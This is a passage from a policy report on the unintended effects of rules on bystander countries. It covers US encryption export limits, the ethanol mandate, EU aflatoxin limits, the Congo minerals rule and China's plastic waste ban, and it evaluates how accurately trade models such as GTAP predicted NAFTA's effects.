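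Seven cryptographers and security experts, including Matt Blaze, Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, published a warning the same year that the keys were too weak. They calculated that someone with 400 dollars of equipment could break a 40-bit key in five hours, at about 8 cents per key. They recommended at least 75 bits, or 90 for information that had to stay secret for 20 years. They correctly predicted the risk to people using weak encryption in the 1990s, but their warning did not cover people with strong encryption in 2015.

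In 1997 a group that included several of the same people criticized the government's proposed alternative, which was to allow stronger encryption if the authorities could obtain the keys. They argued that this access would make systems more complicated and create new weaknesses. Their warning more closely resembles what went wrong, although it was about a different policy.

Nobody in the main policy debate seems to have predicted that the weak encryption modes would outlast the export rules and endanger people the rules had never restricted. David Wagner and Bruce Schneier came closest in *Analysis of the SSL 3.0 Protocol* (1996). They noted that in the previous version of SSL, an attacker could secretly force an American user down to export-strength encryption, and they found a related weakness in the new version. They had identified how the harm would happen almost 20 years before it did,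 but they treated it as an engineering fault to repair.

After the 2015 discoveries, browser makers began refusing the short keys and websites switched off the old modes. But in 2016 another team reported DROWN, a flaw that also exploited export-strength encryption and affected about a third of all servers offering secure web pages.

### Why only the chip buyers had someone to fight for them

The chip agreement raised prices within two years. A computer maker in Hamburg or Singapore could see the increase on its invoices, and its government could complain to GATT and ask Japan to stop. The encryption limits changed the design of software, and their full consequences took about two decades to appear. A visitor to a badly configured website in 2014 could not have noticed the danger. Researchers found it 15 years after the policy ended, when there was no longer a rule to challenge.

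Encryption controls had organised opponents in the 1990s, but those opponents were concerned with other harms. Civil liberties groups objected to surveillance and to limits on publishing computer code, and software companies objected to losing sales. The Computer Systems Policy Project, which computer makers had founded to fight the chip agreement, warned that American companies could lose tens of billions of dollars in revenue. When the government relaxed the rules in 2000, those companies could sell strong encryption abroad and had little reason to pay for removing the weak modes from other people's servers.

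The effects of both policies outlasted the policies themselves. Japanese chipmakers kept restricting output after MITI withdrew its production controls, and websites kept accepting export-strength keys after the US government stopped requiring them. Chip prices fell once demand weakened and new producers expanded, but the export-strength encryption modes remained until people removed them from the software.

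## What did earlier rules on biofuel, food safety, minerals and waste do to bystanders?

Researchers have measured the foreign side effects of some rules on farming, food, mining and waste far more thoroughly than those of chip controls. In four cases, we can compare what people expected with what happened.

### The US ethanol mandate and food prices

Since 2005, US law has required fuel companies to use a minimum amount of biofuel, mostly ethanol made from corn. Congress wanted the country to import less oil, support farmers and cut greenhouse gas emissions. The first target was 7.5 billion gallons a year by 2012. In December 2007 Congress raised it to 36 billion by 2022, of which corn ethanol could supply up to 15 billion.

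People abroad who eat American corn had no vote on US ethanol policy. Condon, Klemick and Wolverton (2013), in *Impacts of Ethanol Policy on Corn Prices*, put the US share of world corn exports at about a third in 2011–12. They cite an estimate that a 20 to 40% rise in the corn price raises American grocery prices by only 1 or 2%, because most of what shoppers pay for is processing, packaging and transport. Poor families abroad buy more of their food as raw grain. If a Guatemalan family earns $1,500 a year and spends $300 of it on corn, and local prices follow the world price, a 20% rise costs it $60, or 4% of its income. A family that sells more corn than it eats would gain.

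The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the programme. Its *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2007) used a model of American farming to forecast that the first mandate would raise the US corn price in 2012 by 8%, or by 17% if ethanol use grew as fast as government energy forecasters expected. US corn exports would fall from 2 billion bushels to 1.6 or 1.3 billion. EPA therefore knew that foreigners would get less American corn, and its model included crop supply and demand in 37 foreign regions. But EPA stated that the analysis covered only impacts in the United States, and it did not estimate what foreigners would lose. It also left out emissions from land that farmers abroad might clear to replace the missing exports. EPA said it had no means of modelling these emissions, and admitted that counting them would lower the rule's benefits.

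In February 2008, two months after Congress raised the target, Searchinger, Heimlich and colleagues published *Use of U.S. Croplands for Biofuels Increases Greenhouse Gases*, which estimated what EPA had left out. They used a world farming model to simulate an extra 56 billion litres (about 15 billion gallons) of American corn ethanol a year by 2016. In the simulation, corn prices rose by 40%, soybean prices by 20% and wheat prices by 17%. The ethanol used the corn from 12.8 million hectares of US land, and farmers brought 10.8 million hectares of new land into use, including 2.8 million in Brazil and 2.3 million in China and India.

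Clearing a hectare released 351 tonnes of carbon dioxide on average, while ethanol from a hectare of corn saved only 1.8 tonnes a year compared with petrol. The time needed to make up for the clearing is therefore about

$$\frac{10.8 \times 351}{12.8 \times 1.8} \approx 165\ \text{years}$$

Searchinger and colleagues' own figure is 167 years, which fell to 34 years under much more favourable assumptions about crop yields, land and technology. They also calculated that the world would eat 0.9% less meat and 0.6% less dairy, and that about half of this reduction would mean poorer diets in developing countries.

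When EPA wrote the rules for the larger mandate, it considered effects abroad, partly because Congress had told it to count emissions from changes in land use. EPA's *Regulation of Fuels and Fuel Additives* (2010) forecast that the mandate would leave the world corn price 3.1% higher in 2022 and world food consumption 2.4 million tonnes (0.11%) lower. That is about 300 grams a year for each person alive, or 3 kilograms each if the whole loss fell on 800 million undernourished people. EPA did not estimate who would eat less, and wrote that effects on global nutrition were beyond the scope of its analysis.

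EPA's 3% is so much lower than Searchinger and colleagues' 40% largely because EPA assumed that companies would make 12.3 billion gallons of corn ethanol in 2022 even without the larger mandate, a figure it took from a 2007 energy forecast. It therefore examined an increase of only 2.7 billion gallons, along with other biofuels. The GAO noted that EPA had not evaluated how much of the expansion would have happened without the rule.

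The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2011), a free-market group, and ActionAid USA, an anti-poverty charity, formally asked EPA to correct its analysis, which had left out hunger. They cited a study by Indur Goklany of deaths from biofuel policies. In its reply, EPA (2012) pointed out that Goklany had studied biofuel policies worldwide, not the increase due to one American law. It added that the volumes were small relative to global supply, so effects on poverty and deaths were "appropriately beyond the scope" of its work.

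Later estimates of the price effect are mostly larger than EPA's. *Commodity Storage and the Market Effects of Biofuel Policies* (Carter, Rausser and Smith, 2017) estimates that corn prices from 2006 to 2014 were about 30% higher than they would have been without the 2007 law. *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard* (Lark, Hendricks and colleagues, 2022) estimates increases of 31% for corn, 20% for wheat and 19% for soybeans. Aaron Smith worked on both studies, so they are not independent. The estimates are also very uncertain, and the 2022 paper's 95% confidence interval for corn is 5% to 70%.

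Condon and colleagues reviewed 19 studies and found that each extra billion gallons of ethanol raised corn prices by 2 to 3% on average in the long run. That is about half the effect per gallon that Lark and colleagues found. Estimates of how much of the 2007–09 jump in corn prices was due to biofuels range from 17 to 70%. Resources' *The Impacts of Biofuel Mandates on Food Prices and Emissions* reports a model in which world food prices rise by 32% between 2007 and 2022 with American and European mandates and by 15% without them.

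Alarcon Falconi, Kazemiparkouhi and colleagues (2022), in *Inconsistencies in domestic land use change study*, objected that Lark and colleagues had relied on 2006 to 2010, the only five-year period since 2006 in which corn prices and ethanol demand rose together. From 2006 to 2021 the two were uncorrelated. Lark, Hendricks and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Falconi et al*, stood by their price analysis. The lack of correlation is weak evidence against an effect, because good harvests can lower prices even when ethanol demand keeps them higher than they would otherwise be. But the choice of years is a fair reason to distrust the precise figure of 31%.

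High oil prices also complicate the matter, because they make ethanol worth buying even if no law requires it. In April 2008 the governor of Texas asked EPA to temporarily halve the mandate because expensive corn was hurting the state's livestock farmers. According to Condon and colleagues, EPA found that oil was so expensive that the mandate was probably not affecting ethanol use. EPA refused the request. EPA's *Renewable Fuel Standard; Decision Regarding the State of Texas Request* states that the law allows a waiver on economic grounds only for severe harm to "a State, region, or the United States". Hunger in Guatemala would therefore not have counted.

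The estimates did little to change the policy. In 2011 ten international organisations, including the World Bank and the UN's food agency, advised the G20 governments to drop biofuel subsidies and mandates. The US ethanol tax credit and import tariff expired that December, but the mandate stayed. Higher required volumes for 2026 and 2027 took effect in June 2026 (AgWired, *Clean Fuels Thanks President for Higher RFS Volumes*, 2026). That October, EPA proposed requiring other companies to supply all the biofuel that it had recently exempted small refineries from supplying (AgriNews, *EPA proposes reallocation of SRE volumes*, 2026).

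Bystanders did not get the climate benefit that might have made up for higher food prices. In 2010 EPA calculated that corn ethanol would cause 21% less greenhouse gas than petrol, just above the 20% reduction required by law. It expected nearly all the damage from new farmland to occur abroad. Lark and colleagues found so much new farmland in the United States that, with EPA's other figures unchanged, ethanol caused 24% more greenhouse gas than petrol.

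### The European limit on aflatoxin

Aflatoxin is a poison from moulds that grow on groundnuts, corn and dried fruit in warm climates, and it causes liver cancer. In 1998 the European Union agreed common limits to protect its consumers and replace differing national rules. Ready-to-eat groundnuts could contain up to 4 parts per billion, and those that still needed sorting or other treatment could contain up to 15. Farmers in Senegal or the Gambia had no say in European law, though their governments could object at the World Trade Organization (WTO).

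The best-known forecast is *Saving Two in a Billion* (2001), by the World Bank economists Tsunehiro Otsuki, John Wilson and Mirvat Sewadeh. They used a gravity model of trade between 15 European and 9 African countries from 1989 to 1998. European countries still had different limits in those years, and those with stricter limits imported less from Africa than their size and distance would suggest. From this, the economists calculated that the new EU limits would reduce African exports of cereals, dried fruit and nuts to Europe by 64%, or 670 million dollars a year, compared with a looser international standard. The new limits would prevent about 1.4 deaths a year per billion people, or one death every two years in the EU of the time.

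Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, cited an early version of the estimate in a 2001 speech. He said Africa was already losing 750 million dollars a year, although the figure was a model's prediction.

Yuan Xiong and John Beghin checked the prediction for groundnuts in *Does European Aflatoxin Regulation Hurt Groundnut Exporters from Africa?* (2012). They also used a gravity model, but had data from after 2002, when the EU harmonised and tightened its limits. Using several estimation methods, they found no significant effect of the limits on whether an African country sold groundnut products to a European one, or on how much it sold. Trade depended instead on how many groundnuts the African countries produced.

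One reason for the difference is that the forecast used a comparison between countries to predict change over time. Suppose Germany had a strict limit and France a loose one, and France bought more African groundnuts because of its colonial ties with Senegal. A model that did not fully account for those ties would attribute some of the gap to Germany's limit and wrongly predict that French imports would collapse once France adopted the same limit.

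The baseline also made the forecast look more alarming than it was. The 64% is the difference between projected exports under the EU limits and under the international standard. Several European countries already had strict limits, so adopting the EU's changed less for their suppliers. Suppose a country bought 100 tonnes under its old limit, and would have bought 150 under the international standard and 90 under the EU's. The difference between the two projections is 40%, but the exporter loses only 10% of its existing sales.

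Africa's groundnut trade had also been shrinking for decades before the limits, partly because of drought, plant disease and poor prices for farmers. In the World Bank study *Barrier, Catalyst, or Distraction?* (2008), Luz Diaz Rios and Steven Jaffee examined the industry itself and argued that weak competitiveness had reduced its exports to Europe more than European standards had. The limits were less of a threat to exporters of groundnut oil, because refining removes aflatoxin.

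The forecast of large losses therefore looks like a false alarm for groundnuts, but perhaps not for cereals or dried fruit, which Xiong and Beghin did not test. A real loss can also fail to reach statistical significance. For example, an estimated 10% fall in exports, with a confidence interval from a 35% fall to a 15% rise, would count as "no significant effect".

Export volumes also don't show what exporters spent to keep their customers. If a trader pays $50 a tonne to test and sort groundnuts worth $1,000 a tonne, the trade figures stay the same, but the trader or the farmers lose 5% of the price. Sorting may leave the most contaminated nuts for sale in Africa, where aflatoxin kills far more people than in Europe. But a farmer who learns to dry nuts properly for export may also sell safer ones at home.

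Before the forecast came out, the European Commission raised its proposed limit for groundnuts awaiting treatment from 10 to 15 parts per billion, after exporting countries complained at the WTO. In 2010 the EU raised its limits for almonds, hazelnuts and pistachios to match new international standards, but kept the limit of 4 parts per billion for ready-to-eat groundnuts.

### American reporting rules for Congolese minerals

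Armed groups in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo have long taxed or controlled mines. In July 2010 the US Congress tried to cut off this money with section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banking. The section requires companies listed on American stock markets to investigate and report whether the tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold in their products comes from Congo or its nine neighbours, but it does not ban these minerals.

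Congress meant to help the Congolese, but the miners who dug the ore by hand had no say in the decision. Congress also included neighbours such as Rwanda and Tanzania, which were third countries in the strict sense, because smugglers could carry Congolese ore across the border.

In *Trading Conflict for Development* (2009), Nicholas Garrett and Harrison Mitchell warned against driving buyers away. They argued that the mineral trade supported a great many people in eastern Congo and that reforming it would do more good than stopping it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, did not issue its detailed rule and official analysis until August 2012. The SEC estimated that about 6,000 companies would spend $3 billion to $4 billion at first and $207 million to $609 million a year afterwards, but said it could not quantify the humanitarian benefits.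 It mentioned commenters' fears of a boycott but did not estimate how much one would harm the Congolese.

The boycott began about three years before the first company reports were due in May 2014. Congo's president suspended mining in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011. In April 2011, metal smelters that supplied the electronics industry largely stopped buying ore from the region unless someone could certify its origin, which was rarely possible at the time. For a phone maker, buying tin from Indonesia was easier than proving that a Congolese mine had no links to a militia.

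*Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?* (2017), by Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim, compared violence in areas of eastern Congo with more and fewer of the affected mines, before and after the policies. It found that militias looted civilians more often after the policies, and that fighting moved towards gold mines, where the boycott had less effect because gold is easy to smuggle. Parker and Vadheim explain the looting with an idea from Mancur Olson. A militia that lives by taxing a mine has some reason to keep the miners safe and working, but if the mine stops making money, the militia may rob villages instead.

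In *More Legislation, More Violence?* (2018), Nik Stoop, Marijke Verpoorten and Peter van der Windt extended the comparison to later years. They estimated that in an area with an average number of tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, the law had increased battles by 44%, looting by 51% and violence against civilians by 28% relative to earlier averages.

Both studies have to separate the law's effects from those of other events. The M23 rebel movement fought the Congolese army in the east in 2012 and 2013, and Congo's own mining suspension came within weeks of the American law. Comparing areas within eastern Congo is also less reliable if militias move between them. Suppose a tin area and a gold area each have ten attacks a year, and a militia responsible for five attacks a year moves from one to the other. The two areas then differ by ten attacks a year, although the total is unchanged.

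In *Good Intentions Gone Bad?*, Jeffrey Bloem re-examined the evidence for the whole Great Lakes region of Africa rather than only eastern Congo. Studying a wider area reduces the problem of militias moving in or out, but it includes more unrelated conflicts. He did not find that the law had made the region more peaceful.

In *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights* (2016), Parker, Jeremy Foltz and David Elsea compared infant deaths in villages near the affected mines with those in other villages, before and after the boycott. They used a national health survey in which mothers reported their children's births and deaths. Their most cautious estimate is that the probability of a baby dying before age one rose by 143% near those mines, from about 60 to 146 per 1,000 births. They also found some evidence that mothers who had lost income bought less health care.

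An increase that large deserves caution, because a national survey includes relatively few births near any particular group of mines, and families may have moved away from the fighting or the closed mines. But even a quarter of the effect would mean about 20 more deaths per 1,000 births. The SEC's estimate of 3 to 4 billion dollars did not include harms of this kind.

An industry scheme for tagging sacks of ore gradually reopened part of the legal trade. In 2017 the SEC's staff said they would not recommend enforcement action against companies that skipped the most demanding part of the reports, though the rule remains in force. The EU's law on these minerals has applied since 2021 and covers high-risk areas anywhere in the world, so it gives buyers less reason to avoid Congo in particular. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office reported finding no evidence that the American rule had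 reduced violence in eastern Congo.

### China's ban on plastic waste

For 25 years rich countries sent much of their used plastic to China, where factories turned it into new goods. Some of it was too dirty to recycle, and people burned or dumped it. On 18 July 2017 China notified the WTO that it would ban imports of 24 kinds of waste, including household plastics, to protect health and the environment. The ban would take effect by the end of the year, which gave other countries a little over five months' notice.

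The waste went instead to the countries that had been left out. China imported about 7.35 million tonnes of plastic waste in 2016. Malaysia's imports rose from about 290,000 tonnes that year to about 870,000 in 2018. Thailand's rose from about 70,000 to 550,000 tonnes over the same period, and Vietnam's from roughly 340,000 tonnes in 2016 to 550,000 in 2017. These trade figures are rounded, vary between sources and exclude smuggled waste.

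Together the three increases come to nearly 1.3 million tonnes a year. That is only about a sixth of what China had been taking, but Malaysia's imports still tripled. In Jenjarom, a town near Kuala Lumpur, dozens of illegal recycling plants opened, and residents complained of breathing trouble from burning plastic. Licensed recyclers benefited from plentiful, cheap material.

China's policy was very probably the main cause of the diversion. Nothing else happened in 2017 that would have made three neighbouring countries import so much more plastic at once, and some Chinese recyclers moved their businesses to Malaysia. But the harm in Jenjarom also required exporters willing to send dirty plastic and local officials who failed to stop illegal plants. China had been suffering the same harm, and it is hard to argue that it had a duty to keep suffering it.

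The most widely quoted forecast came from *The Chinese Import Ban and Its Impact on Global Plastic Waste Trade*, by Amy Brooks, Shunli Wang and Jenna Jambeck. They extended the past trend in China's imports and calculated that the ban would displace 111 million tonnes of plastic waste by 2030, or about 8.5 million a year. The study came out in June 2018, almost six months after the ban took effect, when Malaysian and Vietnamese ports were already receiving the waste. It did not predict how much each country would receive.

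Most of the plastic waste that China stopped importing stayed in the exporting countries, where some went to landfill or incinerators. Greenpeace East Asia found that plastic waste exports from 21 major exporting countries roughly halved between 2016 and 2018. Zongguo Wen and colleagues estimated in *Nature Communications* (2021) that the changes in trade after China's ban reduced environmental costs worldwide by about 2.35 billion euros a year, although they added to global warming. That estimate is a modelled global total, so pollution could still have worsened in places such as Jenjarom, Malaysia.

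As WTO members, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam could all have read China's notification, but it described what China would stop importing and did not cover where the waste would go. The objections came mainly from exporters such as the United States and the EU, which wanted more time. Recycling companies expected South-east Asia to take some of the plastic, as it had in 2013 when China temporarily tightened its inspections. In a 2014 report for the International Solid Waste Association, Costas Velis had warned that the trade depended heavily on China, but he wrote mostly about the risk that exporters would lose their main customer. Nobody seems to have published a forecast before January 2018 of how many tonnes the three countries should prepare for.

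They reacted within months of the ban. Vietnam stopped issuing new import licences in mid-2018, and Malaysia suspended the permits of 114 factories that July. Malaysia later sent thousands of tonnes of waste back to the countries it came from. In 2019 the members of the Basel Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous waste, agreed that from 2021 exporters would need the receiving country's consent before sending mixed or dirty plastic. Thailand banned all plastic waste imports in January 2025, seven years after China. That July, Malaysia stopped accepting plastic waste from countries outside the treaty, including the United States, which never ratified it.

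## How well do economic models predict effects on other countries?

To predict how much more a Guatemalan family will pay for corn, or how much plastic waste will arrive in Malaysia, an official needs a model of how buyers and sellers will respond. Economists use models of a single market, models that estimate a rule's effect from past trade, and computer models of the whole world economy. They can answer more questions with the larger models, but those models have a mixed record of predicting the effects of past trade agreements.

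### A single market

The simplest model needs the size of the change in demand and two elasticities, which measure how strongly people respond to a price. If a 1% price rise leads farmers to grow 0.1% more food, the elasticity of supply is 0.1. If it leads people to buy 0.05% less, the elasticity of demand is −0.05. When a policy adds to demand, the price rises until extra production and lower consumption together fill the gap:

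$$\frac{\Delta p}{p} \approx \frac{s}{\varepsilon_S + |\varepsilon_D|}$$

Here $s$ is the extra demand as a share of world supply, $\varepsilon_S$ is the elasticity of supply and $\varepsilon_D$ the elasticity of demand.

*Identifying Supply and Demand Elasticities of Agricultural Commodities* (Roberts and Schlenker, 2010) applies this formula to the US ethanol mandate. It treats corn, wheat, rice and soybeans as a single food, measured in calories. Making 11 billion gallons of ethanol takes about 5% of the world's calories from these crops. With a supply elasticity of 0.10 and a demand elasticity of −0.05, the price rises by 0.05 / 0.15, or about a third. But up to a third of the calories in the corn may come back as animal feed, which could cut the 5% to 3.3% and the price rise to 22%.

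Those are round numbers. Roberts and Schlenker's own estimates were 30% without recycled feed and 20% with it. The final version of the study, Roberts and Schlenker (2013), also gives 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of 14 to 35%.

The elasticities are hard to measure because a price can rise either when people want more or when farmers produce less. Roberts and Schlenker separated the two using harvest shocks, which come mostly from the weather. A bad harvest raises this year's price without any change in what people want to eat, so it shows how buyers respond to price. It also runs down stocks and raises the price farmers expect next year, so it shows how much more they plant. When Roberts and Schlenker used raw prices instead, the elasticities were 0.016 and −0.017, and the predicted price rise was almost 200%.

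Nobody can check the 20% estimate directly, but it is close to others. Condon and colleagues found an average increase of 2 to 3% per billion gallons, which would imply a 22 to 33% rise in corn prices. In *Identifying Agricultural Demand and Supply Elasticities*, Berry, Roberts and Schlenker (2012) changed the statistical assumptions and again got 30% before accounting for recycled feed. Two of the three had also written the original study.

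To estimate the harm a price rise does to one country, an official needs to know that country's net imports. A country that imports 2 million tonnes of grain a year at 250 dollars a tonne would pay up to 100 million dollars more a year if the price rose 20%. Exporting countries gain. Roberts and Schlenker estimate that consumers worldwide lose 155 billion dollars a year if no feed is recycled, with gains to producers offsetting most of that loss.

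The model assumes one world price, so it leaves out transport costs, tariffs and differences between crops. It also leaves out the period in which markets adjust. Roberts and Tran (2012) found that the mandate may have worsened the initial price spike, and poor families can go hungry during a spike even if the price later settles.

The rough estimates for memory chips earlier in this report used the same formula, with a supply elasticity of zero and a demand elasticity of −0.2. With those values, the formula gives a 3% rise in memory prices from South Korea's purchase of 50,000 AI processors. If the demand elasticity were −0.1, the estimated rise would be 6%.

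### Gravity models

Gravity models, which predict trade from countries' size and the distance between them, can also be used to estimate how much a rule reduces it. Economists collect data on many pairs of countries and find the coefficients that best fit an equation such as

$$\log X_{ij} = a + b\log Y_i + c\log Y_j - d\log D_{ij} + \beta R_{ij} + \dots$$

where $X_{ij}$ is what country $i$ exports to country $j$, $Y$ is national income, $D_{ij}$ is the distance between them, and $R_{ij}$ is 1 if the rule applies to their trade and 0 if it doesn't. The version in Kehoe (2014), *The Challenge of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reform*, also includes tariffs, income per person, and whether the two countries share a border, a language or a colonial past.

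$\beta$ measures the rule's effect on exports. If $\beta$ is −0.22, the equation predicts that exports under the rule will be $e^{-0.22}$, or about 0.80, times what they would be without it. A country that sold 50 million dollars' worth of the product would lose about 10 million dollars in sales, but it would lose less income than that if it could sell something else.

That reading is only right if the pairs with the rule and the pairs without it are otherwise alike. The forecast that European aflatoxin limits would cut African exports by 64% was probably wrong partly for this reason. Estimates of the effects of trade agreements have the same problem, because governments choose which countries to sign them with. *Quantitative Trade Models* (Kehoe, Pujolàs and Rossbach, 2017) cites a study in which accounting for that choice made the estimated effect of free trade agreements five times as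 large.

Effects on third countries are also hard to model because a barrier between two countries changes their trade with everyone else. In 1995 the economist John McCallum estimated that Canadian provinces traded about 22 times as much with each other as with comparable US states. James Anderson and Eric van Wincoop later showed that his method greatly overstated the border's effect. Provinces that face a barrier with every US state trade more with each other, which inflates the comparison.

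A gravity model also needs a past rule that resembles the new one. Europe had varied its aflatoxin limits for years before 1998, but no earlier policy resembles a worldwide licence requirement for AI chips.

### General equilibrium models

A general equilibrium model starts from the accounts of a base year, which record what each industry in each country bought, what it paid its workers and where it sold its output. Economists then calibrate the model by choosing parameters that make it reproduce the base year exactly, so its fit to that year is not evidence that the model is right.

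Most of these models treat a product from one country as different from the same product made in another, an assumption that takes its name from the economist Paul Armington. If $q_C$ and $q_M$ are the quantities of servers that a buyer gets from China and Malaysia, and $p_C$ and $p_M$ are their prices, then

$$\frac{q_C}{q_M} = k\left(\frac{p_C}{p_M}\right)^{-\sigma}$$

Modellers calculate $k$ from the base-year accounts after choosing $\sigma$, the Armington elasticity, which measures how easily one country's product replaces another's. They usually take $\sigma$ from other studies, because one year's accounts don't show how buyers react when prices change. If a tariff makes Chinese servers 10% more expensive, the predicted fall in purchases from China relative to Malaysia is 25% if $\sigma$ is 3 and 53% if it is 8.

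The modeller represents a policy as a change in a tariff or another trade cost, and the computer searches for new prices and wages at which supply equals demand in every market. A tariff raises revenue for the government, but economists treat paperwork and delays as "iceberg" costs, which provide revenue to nobody, as if part of each shipment melted on the way. The model then gives the change in trade, production and income for every country, including those that took no part in the policy. OECD/WTO used this kind of model to estimate the effects of data rules because the other two kinds do not give such results.

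The income results depend on assumed elasticities too. In a large class of trade models, the change in a country's real income depends only on the share of spending that goes on its own products, $\lambda$, and on how strongly trade responds to trade costs, $\theta$:

$$\frac{W_{\text{new}}}{W_{\text{old}}} = \left(\frac{\lambda_{\text{new}}}{\lambda_{\text{old}}}\right)^{-1/\theta}$$

Suppose a foreign export control raises the share of a country's spending that goes to its own products from 80% to 82%. The country's real income falls by 0.8% if $\theta$ is 3, but by only 0.3% if $\theta$ is 8, because a high $\theta$ means that home products are good replacements for the missing imports.

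### What happened after NAFTA

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) of 1994 removed most tariffs between the United States, Canada and Mexico. Several teams had forecast its effects with general equilibrium models. *Capturing NAFTA's Impact With Applied General Equilibrium Models*, by Kehoe and Kehoe, reports forecast gains of 2 to 5% of GDP for Mexico, about 0.1% for the United States and none for Canada.

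Timothy Kehoe later compared three of the best-known models with the data in *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models* (2003; published as a book chapter in 2005). He found that the models had drastically underestimated the growth in trade and had often failed to predict which industries would be affected most.

In *Predicting the effects of NAFTA with the BDS, GTAP, and EK models*, Fox, Shikher and Tsigas (2015) give figures for one of these forecasts, from the Michigan model, and for two models they ran after the event. One is the Global Trade Analysis Project (GTAP) model, which many governments use. The other is a newer design in which producers within an industry differ in productivity.

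| Change relative to GDP, 1989–2008 | Actual | Michigan forecast | GTAP | Newer design |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Canadian exports | 67% | 4% | 24% | 45% |
| Canadian imports | 58% | 4% | 17% | 37% |
| Mexican exports | 120% | 51% | 79% | 130% |
| Mexican imports | 64% | 34% | 42% | 58% |
| US exports | 39% | 3% | 11% | 24% |
| US imports | 46% | 2% | 8% | 18% |
| Correlation with actual changes | | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

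(The GTAP figures are not relative to GDP, but the difference is small.)

A correlation of 1 means that predictions and outcomes rise and fall together, and 0 means that they are unrelated. A forecast can have a perfect correlation with the outcome even if every figure in it is ten times too small. The Michigan forecast got the direction right in all six rows and did fairly well on the ranking, since it correctly had Mexican exports growing most. But US imports grew 20 times as much as it predicted.

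A government can decide which countries to consult by ranking them by how much they are likely to lose, even without exact amounts. If it has promised compensation, it needs the amounts too.

The ranking was much less accurate for individual industries. Fox and colleagues found that the Michigan forecast had a correlation of only 0.31 with the actual changes in 32 flows of goods between the United States and its two neighbours. Kehoe tested a forecast of Canadian and US exports to Mexico by the Mexican economist Horacio Sobarzo and found a correlation of −0.12. Sobarzo's model predicted that beverage exports would shrink by 2% relative to Mexico's GDP, but they grew by 189%.

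### Have the models improved?

In Fox and colleagues' test of the same 32 flows, GTAP reached a correlation of 0.86 and the newer design 0.95. But they knew how NAFTA had turned out, and for barriers other than tariffs they had to use estimates from 1999 to 2001, which a forecaster in 1993 could not have had.

Their results also show that GTAP's predictions depend heavily on the assumed elasticities. Mexico's share of US textile imports rose by 292%. GTAP predicted a rise of 176% with its standard elasticities, 70% with all of them set to 3, and 292% with all of them set to 8. The last prediction matches the actual rise, but with the same setting GTAP predicted a 131% rise in Mexico's share of US chemical imports, when the actual rise was 46%.

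Kehoe and colleagues got less favorable results when they tested the GTAP model on four later trade agreements: US–Australia, US–Chile, China–Chile and China–New Zealand. For each direction of trade, they compared the predicted growth of each industry's exports with actual growth between 2002 and 2015. The correlation averaged zero across the eight directions, and the highest was 0.27.

A far simpler method did better than GTAP in all eight cases. Kehoe and colleagues identified the products that a country already exported to its partner in small amounts, which together made up a tenth of its sales there, and predicted that industries with many such products would grow most. The average correlation between predicted and actual growth was 0.49. Kehoe, Rossbach and Ruhl (2015), in *Using the new products margin to predict the industry-level impact*, had already found that this method outperformed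 the original NAFTA forecasts.

An earlier version of the GTAP study, Kehoe, Pujolas and Rossbach (2016), also tested a more modern model of NAFTA, by Lorenzo Caliendo and Fernando Parro. The correlation between its predictions and actual outcomes averaged −0.01, ranging from −0.68 to 0.54. Removing the links between industries, which are one of the main reasons for building such a large model, barely changed its accuracy.

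For Mexican exports to the United States, this model had a correlation of −0.17, while the similar model that Fox and colleagues tested had a correlation of 0.98. Differences between the tests may explain part of the gap. Fox and colleagues used 8 broad industries instead of 20, and they removed non-tariff barriers as well as tariffs. They also measured Mexico's share of US imports instead of the growth of its exports, so a boom in US demand for electronics from every country would not count against their model. The models may therefore be better at predicting which suppliers gain within a broad industry than at predicting how much any narrow industry will grow.

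Kehoe and colleagues suggest two main causes of the poor results. Modellers enter only the tariff cut, but an agreement can also lower costs that nobody measures. They also assume that an industry's elasticity is the same between every pair of countries, but products that a country barely exports seem to respond much more. Calibrated models are particularly poor at predicting new trade. If a country bought nothing from a supplier in the base year, the standard calibration gives that supplier a share of zero, and no price change can raise it.

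### Was it the model or everything else?

A low correlation between predicted and actual changes doesn't prove that a model's estimate of the policy's effects was wrong, because other things change at the same time. For example, fracking raised petroleum from 1.9% to 33.6% of US exports to Chile between 2002 and 2015, so Kehoe and colleagues had to leave petroleum out of their test.

A model of Spain's 1986 tax reform shows the same problem. When Kehoe entered only the reform, the model's predictions of changes in consumer prices had a correlation of −0.08 with the actual changes. Adding two outside events, a fall in the oil price and a bad harvest, raised the correlation to 0.94, but most of that fit came from the events, which gave 0.87 on their own. The model's predictions for public finances are better evidence for it, because they had a correlation of 0.99 with the actual changes using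 the reform alone.

Adão, Costinot and Donaldson (2024), in *Putting Quantitative Models to the Test*, propose a way to separate the policy's effects from those of other events. They subtract the model's predicted change from the actual change. If the model is right about the policy's effects, the remainder is due to other events and should be unrelated to which products the policy hit.

Suppose a model predicts that a tariff on chairs will cut chair imports by 20% and leave imports of lamps, which are not taxed, unchanged. If chair imports fall by 35% and lamp imports by 15%, the unexplained fall is 15 points for both. That looks like a general slump, so the model passes the test. If chair imports fall by only 25% and lamp imports by 15%, the unexplained fall is 5 points for chairs and 15 for lamps. A pattern like this across many products would show that the model exaggerates the tariff's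 effect. The test works only if the government did not choose which products to tax because of the other events that affected imports.

Adão and colleagues applied the test to a leading model of the US–China tariff war of 2018 and 2019. They could not reject its predictions for US welfare and estimated that its average error was small. But the model failed for some individual outcomes, so a model can be useful for one question and unreliable for another.

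These tests provide little evidence about third countries. They concern members of an agreement or the country that imposed the tariffs, and in the tests of GTAP on later agreements, Kehoe and colleagues combined all other countries into a single "rest of the world". Effects on third countries may be harder to predict. Fajgelbaum and colleagues found that after the US–China tariffs, differences in how strongly countries' exporters responded mattered more than what the countries sold. A modeller who gives every country the same elasticities would miss those differences.

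### Modelling AI policy

No published model seems to estimate what the US chip rules of 2025 and 2026 cost third countries. The closest work concerns broader changes. In its *World Trade Report 2025*, the World Trade Organization used a general equilibrium model to project that AI would raise world trade by 34 to 37% and world GDP by 12 to 13% by 2040. The ranges reflect different assumptions about how far poorer countries catch up in technology and policy, so they do not isolate the harm from any one government's controls.

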